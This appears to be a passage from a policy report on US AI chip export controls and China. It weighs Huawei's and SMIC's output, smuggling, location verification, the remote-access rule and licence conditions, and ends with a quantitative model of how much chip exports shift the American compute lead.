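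SMIC probably learns more from making Huawei's phone chips than from making its AI chips. If Huawei sells 40 million phones a year with chips of 137 square millimetres, and SMIC makes them on processes similar to the Ascend 950's, phone chips would take up about three-quarters of the wafers. An American ban on AI chip exports has little effect on the number of phone chips SMIC makes.

### How well Ascend chips work for Chinese developers

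DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers had found that the Ascend 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and have begun to power training runs. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

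Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It still has only about 0.35 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The site runs on the Ascend 910B and 910C, so it may depend heavily on dies from TSMC.

The ban may help Huawei most with software. CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, is years behind, and developers who have to use Ascend chips find its faults and report them. Huawei can then fix the software and design better chips. This learning depends on developers using the chips, so it can continue even when Huawei can't make more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. Nvidia sales would therefore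 slow CANN's improvement, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### Tools and memory

More customers wouldn't help Huawei make more chips at the moment. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, according to an industry analyst quoted by ABC News. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought its chip schedule forward but admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. As with Nvidia, an extra order to Huawei mostly changes who gets a chip.

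High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei with Chinese memory alone are:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
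| CXMT wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory, at year's end | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | 73x | 11x |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7x | 9x |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute | About 200x | About 100x |

As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's chips becomes a bigger problem than the supply of memory. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects it to remain on processes equivalent to 5 nanometres or older until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

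Restriction has also pushed Huawei to find ways around these limits. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. From 2030 it plans to stack processor dies, using bonding tools that American controls mostly don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of these tools, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei's 2030 output will be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

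CXMT may be a better example of Krugman's theory than Huawei. The US ban on exporting high-bandwidth memory to China left Chinese chip designers with few suppliers, which gave CXMT a strong reason to expand. Because that incentive comes from the memory controls, it would remain even if Nvidia could sell AI chips to China freely.

### Beijing's purchasing policy

How much a ban helped Huawei depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without it. Beijing had already begun to steer them away from Nvidia. In autumn 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of two reduced-performance Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, ABC News reported, Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips. Huawei kept much of its protection from Nvidia's competition even after Washington relaxed the ban.

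The H200 is an imperfect test because Washington also attached a 25 percent tariff and a limit on quantity. Beijing's steering is also incomplete, as Nvidia's 678,000 chips show.

American restrictions are part of the reason for Beijing's policy, as supporters of exporting can point out. Chinese chipmakers hurried to become self-sufficient after Washington began cutting off Huawei in 2019. But self-reliance was already a national priority in China's 13th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2016 to 2020, according to Jin and colleagues. Even if the restrictions explain much of the policy, lifting the ban now may do little to reverse their effect, because Beijing would still know that Washington could impose it again.

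### How Chinese developers responded to the controls

Most research on how export controls changed Chinese innovation covers AI developers rather than chipmakers. Jin and colleagues counted how often, around major American policy announcements, people copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. The weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

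This suggests that restriction pushed Chinese developers towards open models and efficiency. However, Chinese companies were releasing popular open models in the same years, which weakens the evidence that restriction caused the change. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the controls seemed to spur China to replace foreign technology with its own. IDC's figures are consistent with this, as 9 of the 11 Chinese suppliers it tracks shipped more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. None of this shows how much they would have shipped with Nvidia in the market.

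### How much extra output restriction caused

By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei will have made about 2.4 million Ascend chips between late 2024 and the end of 2026. The table compares that total with three rough guesses about how many it would have made in 2026 if Washington had let Nvidia sell freely but kept the controls on tools and memory as they are.

| If Nvidia had sold freely | Huawei's 2026 output | Extra Ascend chips due to restriction | Extra SMIC wafers due to restriction |
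|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei still sells everything it can make | 1.5 million | 0% | 0% |
| Huawei loses one sale for every three that Nvidia keeps | 1.15 million | 17% | 9% |
| Huawei's output doesn't grow after 2025 | 0.8 million | 41% | 18% |

The middle row assumes that Nvidia's shipments would have stayed at their early 2025 level, about 1.07 million chips a year higher than now. The one-in-three figure is a judgement, set well below one-for-one because buyers in a shortage would often have taken both companies' chips. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about yields and phone sales. It counts only 2026 wafers, so including earlier years would make its percentages smaller.

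The limits on Nvidia's sales have therefore probably raised Huawei's cumulative output by between 0 and 40 percent, most likely by 15 to 20 percent. The effect on SMIC's experience is about half as large. At a 10 percent learning rate, 9 percent more experience would cut the cost of a die by a little over 1 percent. Even 18 percent more experience at a 20 percent learning rate would cut it by only about 5 percent.

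Attributing all the market share Nvidia has lost since it held 95 percent to the controls gives a much larger estimate. With 5 percent of IDC's market of about two million chips per half-year, Chinese companies would have sold 100,000 chips, but Huawei and the four smaller suppliers actually sold about 940,000. This estimate assumes that without the controls, Beijing would never have promoted Chinese chips and Huawei could have found no customers of its own. It also counts the sales that restriction brought Huawei but not the chips it stopped Huawei from making. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept ordering dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. American restrictions as a whole have almost certainly reduced the number of AI chips that Chinese companies produce.

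## How much influence over AI safety chip sales give the seller

Even if an export-first strategy puts American chips in most of the world's data centres, it makes AI safer only if someone in the United States can use that position to change how people develop AI. There are six main ways to try.

| Channel | What it can enforce | When it lapses | What strengthens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in export licences | Who gets chips, how many, and who may use them | Mostly at delivery, unless someone keeps checking | Selling, if buyers have no unconditional source |
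| Location checks | Where a chip is | When the owner defeats the check or retires the chip | Selling |
| Later chips and software updates | Whatever a buyer will do to keep supplies coming | When the buyer finds another supplier | Selling |
| Rented access | Who uses the chips, how many and for how long | Never for future use, immediately for models already trained | Renting instead of selling |
| A lead over rivals | Nothing abroad, but it gives time for caution at home | When rivals catch up | Restricting sales to China |
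| Bargaining over an agreement | Whatever the other side accepts | Once the chips are sold or unwanted | Holding back something the other side wants |

### What the licences require

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China is the most detailed public example of export conditions. It caps volume and requires exporters to certify that the sales won't delay American orders and that the buyer screens its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. Exporters must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

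These are security conditions, which keep chips away from the wrong people, along with some protection for American supply. A safety condition would cover what a permitted buyer does with the chips, for example by requiring it to test models for dangerous capabilities before release or to report very large training runs. The H200 rule has no such condition. Neither do the published requirements for the American AI Exports Program, though they do require measures to protect models from attackers. No published export terms from 2025 or 2026 seem to include a safety condition, but one may exist in unpublished terms, since individual licences and many details of the Gulf deals are confidential.

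The Biden administration's unenforced diffusion rule came closest to tying chip sales to AI safety, at least in its language. Buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations" would have had access to the most advanced models and large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. But the terms for approved data-centre operators, in a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, mostly concerned location. Operators had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and some could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside a group of close allies.

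### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Even security conditions are hard to enforce. Megaspeed, a Singapore company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect that it passed chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

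According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), the Megaspeed investigation began in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, the month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. But Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names buyers who need a licence for American technology and will probably not get one, until 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), so the listing is not a finding that chips reached China.

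*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and that the listing then stalled for months. The joint statement, which the two departments issued to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, doesn't mention a pause. Either way, the listing can make spare parts harder to get but can't bring back hardware that Nvidia's distributors had already delivered.

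Megaspeed is unlikely to be an isolated case. The two departments say they have charged 17 people in six other investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had far too few resources to trace shipments through long chains of companies and countries.

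Smuggling undermines conditional sales as much as it undermines a ban. A Chinese lab has little reason to accept American terms on H200s if it can get newer chips through Malaysia with no terms. Rhodium Group argues that Washington has to close these smuggling routes whether or not it wants to sell to China, and this seems right.

### What location checks can and can't do

A server at a known location could do the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip is in the region and not in mainland China. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key so that another computer can't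 answer for it.

Chipmakers could probably track their chips soon. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

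Companies might not have to use the strongest method, though. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lists periodic on-site audits as one of several options and gives Commerce up to a year to require any of them. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips back in time. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection follows from the bill's wording.

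Location checks could also allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, according to a 2025 draft of the legislation published by the House Rules Committee. This is one of the few cases where exporting and control directly support each other.

A location check would have caught Megaspeed if it shipped servers to China, but not if it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers.

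To enforce a safety condition, the seller would need something closer to a usage meter on each chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms, including a chip with a usage allowance that runs down as it computes, so that the owner needs a new licence to continue. Governments could use such a chip to enforce a limit on training runs. The security circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus 4 years to get enough of the chips into use. If chipmakers started now, metering would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034, and the H200s and Blackwells already sold would never have it.

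### The remote-access rule

Until last month, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore rent advanced chips from a nearby data centre, although it needed a licence to buy them, a requirement BIS confirmed in May, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026).

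The rule that took effect on 19 November regulates the supply of chips to the data centre. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.
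- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't get around the limit by splitting a cluster.
- The requirement also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

TPP is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

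12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

A cluster of 760 H200s running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk, and most of this year's Claude models stayed under 10^26, ten times as much. The US rule would therefore stop Chinese labs from training frontier models in a single rented data centre, but not from training fairly capable ones. Labs could also rent from several unconnected operators, though training one model that way is harder. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

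The licensing system is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, according to text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It restricts who may train these models but does not regulate how carefully they do it. But Commerce could add safety terms to the licences. For example, it could let a Chinese lab exceed the threshold if an American cloud company ran the data centre and the lab agreed to outside testing.

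Such terms are most practical today when chips are rented. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they connect. Ansari reports that software using this kind of data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A provider that finds a violation can enforce the terms by cutting off access.

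### Later chips, updates and the 5G comparison

Sacks and Kratsios draw a comparison with 5G, where phone companies depended on Huawei for compatible parts, repairs and software updates for as long as their networks lasted. Hiscott pointed out that an Nvidia chip doesn't tie its owner to American models. The chip also keeps working if Nvidia stops sending updates, although it may run new models less efficiently.

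Nvidia's influence therefore depends mostly on the buyer wanting more chips. If a buyer planned to double its compute every year and Washington cut it off, after one year it would have half the compute it had planned, and after two years a quarter. A cutoff is a serious threat to a company trying to keep up with the frontier, though it takes a year or more to hurt. It is a much weaker threat to a buyer that only wants to keep running a model it already has.

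The November rule relies on this kind of dependence. A data centre operator in Johor worries about "future export restrictions" because it expects to buy more American chips. The rule would have little effect on an operator that was content with the chips it had or could get Huawei chips instead.

Huawei's later exclusion from some 5G networks also complicates the use of 5G as an argument for exporting. In 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, partly because American sanctions had made Huawei's supply chain unreliable. Other governments excluded Huawei because they feared the influence that a dominant supplier has.

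### Using leverage drives customers away

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because people want to connect where everyone else does. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. But when a government uses a hub this way, others learn how exposed they are and start looking for ways around it.

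Nvidia is a hub of this kind. Location checks would let Washington track its chips, and licences and the Entity List let Washington cut buyers off. In July 2025, before Congress had passed any tracking requirement, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. The sudden loss of access to Anthropic's models prompted a similar reaction in friendlier countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's unpredictability gives its partners a strategic reason to spread their AI infrastructure across several countries.

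So far, few customers outside China seem to have bought fewer American chips as a result, because Huawei makes too few to be much of an alternative. The seller's leverage will probably weaken faster once Huawei or another supplier has chips to spare.

How Washington uses its leverage should also matter. Customers can plan for a published condition that applies to everyone, but after a sudden cut-off they know that any contract might fail. A safety condition would be easier to accept if American developers faced it too. Federal law doesn't yet require them to pass safety tests before releasing a model, so for now Washington would be asking more of foreign buyers than of its own companies.

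### A lead that leaves room to slow down

The remaining channels don't require anyone to buy American chips. Rhodium Group connects the time a lead gives the United States to the argument that the country can risk pacing its own development only if China slows down too. It attributes that argument to Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls.

It estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington stops H200 sales, smuggling and unregulated remote access.

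| | Renting through American companies | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7x | 12x |
| 2030, if China expands chipmaking slowly | 5x | 17x |
| 2030, if China expands chipmaking quickly | 3x | 5x |

The ratio of American to Chinese compute can be expressed as the time China would need to reach the current American level. If Chinese compute tripled every year (an illustrative rate), closing a 7x gap would take about 21 months and a 12x gap about 27. Strict controls would add about 6 months to the American lead in 2027 and 6 to 13 months in 2030.

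Either policy might leave room for a short pause. In November, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On this arithmetic, even a 3x ratio would give enough lead for one such wait, but several in a row would use up that lead. The lead in models is also shorter than the lead in compute, because Chinese developers copy methods and outputs. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay may be enough for safety if someone uses the time.

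### Bargaining over an agreement

Chips could also be part of an international deal modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology. Ansari describes a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give a country advanced chips if it accepted checks on how it used them.

Chip sales give the seller influence over AI safety only if the other country wants chips it doesn't yet have. The published terms for H200 sales included no promise from Beijing about AI safety, and because Beijing is steering its companies away from the chips, offering more of them now would probably give the seller little influence.

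The technology for checking an agreement is not ready either. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are the least mature. By the time they are widespread, China may make enough good chips of its own to need American ones less. That is a reason to build metering into new chips soon, whichever export policy Washington chooses, because the circuits can't be added to chips that have already been exported.

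### The reply that a country without customers has no influence

Supporters of exporting answer that this leverage depends on having customers. Washington can't put conditions on Huawei's Ascend chips. If operators in Malaysia filled their data centres with Huawei hardware, Chinese labs could rent it without an American licence, and the November rule would not apply. Even restrictions depend on earlier sales for their effect, because losing access matters little to buyers who never used American chips.

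The argument that chip sales bring influence is a good one for third countries. Selling chips there, and especially renting them out through American cloud companies, gives Washington a say over data centres that it would otherwise lack. But this doesn't justify selling without conditions until American market share is secure. Buyers have fewer alternatives now than they are likely to have in five years, so it will get harder to ask for safety terms later.

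The argument is much weaker for China. Nvidia dominated that market before the controls, and there is no sign that Washington got any commitment on AI safety in return. Reopening H200 sales on January's terms would give American officials a list of remote users and a laboratory report on the chips, but no say in what a Chinese lab trains or how it tests the result.

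## How large the volume effect would have to be

The deliberately crude model below, made for this report, estimates how much chips would have to improve with volume for exporting to widen the seller's lead. It compares how exporting and restricting would each change the ratio of the seller's compute to its rival's one chip generation later.

### Deriving the test

The model has five inputs:

- **s** is the share of the seller's cumulative output that restriction would remove.
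- **b** is the steepness of the learning curve, as before. A 20 percent learning rate means a b of 0.32.
- **r** is generational carry-over, from 0 (none of the learning helps the next chip) to 1 (all of it does).
- **m** is the factor by which restriction raises the rival's own cumulative output. If restriction doubles it, m is 2.
- **k** is the factor by which exports raise the rival's compute, after subtracting any home-made chips that the imports displace.

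It also assumes that each side spends a fixed amount on chips, that chips sell at cost and that suppliers can fill every order.

1. Restriction leaves the seller with (1 − s) times the cumulative output it would otherwise have. Exporting therefore multiplies the cost of its current chip by (1 − s)^b, which is less than 1.
2. Only part of that saving carries over, so exporting multiplies the cost of the next chip by (1 − s)^(r·b).
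3. A fixed budget buys more chips as they get cheaper. Exporting therefore multiplies the seller's compute by (1/(1 − s))^(r·b).
4. Restriction gives the rival m times as much practice, which multiplies the rival's compute by m^(r·b).
5. Exporting multiplies the rival's compute by k.

Putting these together,

relative compute if exporting ÷ relative compute if restricting = (1/(1 − s))^(r·b) × m^(r·b) ÷ k

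Exporting comes out ahead if this is more than 1. Taking natural logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, gives the test:

r·b·[ln(1/(1 − s)) + ln m] > ln k

The left side is the benefit of volume, and the right side is the cost of the compute that the rival gains.

Suppose restriction would cut the seller's cumulative output by 15 percent and double the rival's, while exports would raise the rival's compute by half. At a 20 percent learning rate with full carry-over, the extra volume from exporting gives the seller 5 percent more compute. Exporting also keeps the rival from gaining the extra production experience, which improves the seller's relative position by another 25 percent. The combined gain is about 32 percent, less than the 50 percent increase in the rival's compute, so exporting still leaves the seller worse off relative to the rival.

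### Round numbers for China

With the same illustrative inputs (s = 0.15 and k = 1.5), the learning rate that exporting needs to break even depends mostly on m:

| Restriction multiplies the rival's output by | Break-even learning rate, full carry-over | Break-even learning rate, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 82% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 28% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 52% |

The studies of memory chips and foundries found learning rates of about 20 percent, but evidence from other industries suggested that the rate due to volume alone is perhaps 10 percent. At 20 percent, exporting to China is justified only if restriction would triple the rival's output and learning carries over completely. At 10 percent, restriction would have to multiply the rival's output by 12.

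The first row fails so badly because every exported chip counts twice. It adds a little to the seller's large cumulative output and a lot to the rival's small stock of compute. If m is 1 and sales are small, the test reduces to

r·b > seller's cumulative output ÷ rival's compute

with both sides of the fraction in the same units. A seller with six times as much would need an r·b above 6. Full carry-over at a 20 percent learning rate gives 0.32. The further ahead the seller is, the worse this gets, so cheaper chips alone cannot justify selling to a rival that is far behind.

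### Round numbers for third countries

Chips sold to third countries raise the rival's compute only if they are diverted. Suppose these sales make up a fifth of cumulative output (s = 0.2) and diversion raises the rival's compute by 5 percent (k = 1.05), with m = 1.

At a 20 percent learning rate with full carry-over, volume gives the seller 7.4 percent more compute, which is enough for exporting to break even. If carry-over (r) is 0.3, the gain is only 2.2 percent, which is not enough. The break-even learning rate is 14 percent with full carry-over and 40 percent with r at 0.3. At the more cautious 10 percent learning rate, exporting doesn't break even, even with full carry-over.

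Volume alone can therefore justify these sales only if very few chips are diverted. Selling to third countries also brings in research money and paying users, and these benefits matter much more than volume.

### What the evidence says about the inputs

Output lost (s) is close to zero during a shortage. IFP reports that TSMC and the main memory suppliers are so oversubscribed in 2026 that some customers have offered double the regular price. It also reports that Nvidia moved H200 capacity to its Vera Rubin chips, which weakens the argument that the two chips have separate supply chains.

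If suppliers could expand, s would be larger. IFP estimates that Nvidia's cumulative output will reach the equivalent of about 7.7 million B300s by the end of 2026. Producing an extra 26 percent of that year's planned output for China would add 1.1 million, making s about 0.13. The million or so H200s that the January rule allowed would be about 9 percent of all the chips Nvidia made in 2025 and 2026. Both figures are overestimates, because TSMC also learns from other customers' wafers.

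**The rival's compute (k).** IFP expected Chinese companies to get the equivalent of 443,000 B300s in 2026 under a ban, 276,000 of them smuggled. With B30A sales at Nvidia's pre-2022 share, they would get 1.3 million, or 2.9 times as many. China's existing stock is equivalent to roughly 0.8 million B300s if it is a fifth of America's, as IFP's fivefold estimate suggests. Counting that stock brings k down to 1.7. Selling a million H200s instead of B30As would raise China's total by about a fifth from its level under a ban, for a k of 1.2.

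Chinese production is unlikely to make these imports unimportant soon. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, its output would have only 2 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

**The rival's output (m).** The earlier estimate was that limits on Nvidia's sales had raised Huawei's cumulative output by 0 to 40 percent, most likely 15 to 20. Huawei's half-yearly shipments nearly doubled in a year. Even if American policy caused all of that growth, m would be below 2 for those six months and lower for cumulative output.

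ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) is useful here because ITIF opposes broad controls. It estimates that if American chipmakers were cut off from the Chinese market completely, they would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year, and mainland Chinese companies would pick up only $9 billion of that. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would each gain more. The estimate covers all chips, and Chinese companies would probably win a larger share of the AI chip market, because foreign substitutes for AI chips also face controls.

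Beijing's steering of customers towards Chinese chips also points to a low m. However, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies Chinese companies after a 2007 American rule on exports with military uses and concludes that controls can speed up innovation in the country they target. If that applies to Huawei, some of the effect would come through research, which m doesn't measure.

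**Carry-over (r).** r is the share of the new chip's total experience that comes from the old one. Irwin and Klenow estimated a slightly different measure, a carry-over weight, for memory chips. For a company that has made equal numbers of both chips, their weights of 0.36 and 0.13 give r values of about 0.26 and 0.12. In most of the other generations, r was effectively zero. The earlier foundry example gives 0.64. So 0.3 is a reasonable middle value and 0.6 is a high one.

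These ranges give the following break-even learning rates. The middle column uses r = 0.3 and m = 1.2, and the last uses r = 0.6 and m = 1.4, values that favour exporting.

| Sales to China, if supply can expand | Middle inputs | Inputs favourable to exporting |
|---|---|---|
| A million H200s (s = 0.09, k = 1.2) | 78% | 39% |
| B30As at 26% of planned output, counting China's existing chips (s = 0.13, k = 1.7) | 98% | 72% |
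| The same, counting only new chips (s = 0.13, k = 2.9) | Over 99% | 92% |

None of these is close to any credible learning rate. If supply cannot expand, exporting does even worse, because American buyers lose chips. In IFP's fixed-supply scenario, the American lead falls from 11.2x to 3.3x. For exporting to match restriction, restriction would have to multiply Huawei's cumulative output by about 45, even with a 20 percent learning rate and full carry-over.

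### How much diversion third-country sales can bear

The value of k for third countries depends on enforcement. IFP estimates that smuggled chips are 4 percent of American chip production, based on CNAS's estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. American partners buy about a quarter of American chips. If all the smuggled chips pass through those partners, about one in six of the chips they buy ends up in China, and k is about 1.3.

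That probably overstates the effect of selling to third countries, since smugglers would buy some chips in the United States if foreign sales stopped. But smuggling more than doubles China's 2026 supply of new chips in IFP's figures, so k could rise as China's older chips become less important. The figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies legally rent abroad.

### Adding research money and users

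Exports also bring in money, and customers of American AI services pay for research. Two more terms cover these effects:

r·b·[ln(1/(1 − s)) + ln m] + g + u > ln k

Here g is the logarithm of the factor by which export-funded research improves the seller's chips, and u is the same for its models.

On the earlier estimates of how innovation responds to revenue, opening China would make chips about 4 percent faster after three years (g = 0.035) if the response is as weak as the one found for medicines, and 11 percent faster (g = 0.11) if it is as strong as Nvidia's own spending suggests. Those estimates assumed $50 billion a year in revenue, which is about what a million H200s could bring in at the $40,000 to $55,000 a card that IFP reported for 2025, before the 25 percent tariff. Losing a fifth of revenue from third countries gives a g of 0.07 to 0.21.

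Published estimates of the effect on research vary more widely. In ITIF's model, American chip companies cut research spending by 24 percent, or $14 billion, after a complete break with China. If innovation slowed in proportion for three years, chips would end up about 30 percent slower, which gives a g of 0.35. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by contrast, cites a CSIS study of thirty companies that found no harm to innovation from the controls. Even ITIF's figure would not offset B30A sales with a k of 1.7, which would require a g of 0.53. Nvidia's research spending grew while its China sales shrank, so a figure near the bottom of the range is more plausible.

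The value of u follows from the earlier estimate that software progress speeds up by about 4 percent if foreign customers pay for 10 percent more research compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, this speedup gives developers 5 percent more effective compute after a year. Chinese developers seem to catch up with most advances within about a year, so u stays at about 0.05 instead of growing.

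The value of usage data is harder to express as compute, and nobody seems to have done it. This report sets it to zero because the search engines gained so little from 10 percent more data. For China, u is zero altogether because the leading American developers don't sell their models there. It is also zero for third-country sales of chips that run only Chinese or open models.

### Converting the results into months

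If compute triples every year, as assumed earlier, then

months of lead = 12 × ln(change in relative compute) ÷ ln 3

Tripling yearly means doubling every 7.6 months. This is within the range that Del Sozzo and colleagues report, citing estimates that AI's demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months. With a 10-month doubling, every figure in the next table would be about a third larger in magnitude.

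The table shows the effect on the American lead after three years of steady sales. It uses a 10 percent learning rate, r = 0.3, the lower estimate of the response to revenue, and m = 1.2 for China.

| Months of lead gained or lost | Volume | Research money | Users' money | Rival's extra compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, a million H200s | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| China, B30As at 26% of planned output | +0.2 | +0.9 | 0 | −5.8 | −4.8 |
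| Third countries, little diversion (k = 1.05) | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Third countries, IFP's smuggling estimate (k = 1.3) | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −2.9 | −1.4 |

Volume is the smallest source of gain in every row. Doubling the learning rate to 20 percent would add only a few days to any total.

The results change somewhat if every uncertain input favours exporting. The assumptions are then a 20 percent learning rate, r = 0.6, m = 1.4 for China, research that responds strongly to revenue, and no leakage of American model improvements to Chinese developers. In this case, H200 sales roughly break even, but B30A sales still lose two months. Third-country sales gain nearly four months if little is diverted and about one and a half under IFP's smuggling estimate.

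The totals for third countries depend much more on diversion than on learning. Halving smuggling would add more months than any plausible change in the learning rate. Better enforcement could also justify selling more to those countries.

### When the leverage is needed

A Chinese developer can use an imported chip as soon as it is installed, but the extra revenue from selling it probably takes two years or more to produce a better chip.

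If the critical period is 2027, as people with short timelines expect, almost none of the gain from research or volume will have arrived by then. Only the rival's extra compute matters in that case, so the H200 sales shorten the lead by two months and the B30A sales by nearly six.

The research gain keeps growing while sales continue. The next table shows how many years it takes to make up for the exported compute. The years are counted from when the first extra revenue results in finished chips, so the full wait is at least two years longer than each figure.

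| Steady sales | Weak response to revenue | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| China, a million H200s | 14 years | 5 years |
| China, B30As at 26% of planned output | 20 years | 6 years |
| Third countries, IFP's smuggling estimate | 8 years | 3 years |
| Third countries, little diversion | Under a year | Under a year |

The time in the last row is short because users' money covers the cost almost immediately, before the research gain matters. The longer times are very rough because they depend on k staying constant and on American chip improvements not reaching China. The second condition is unlikely to hold when China is buying the chips.

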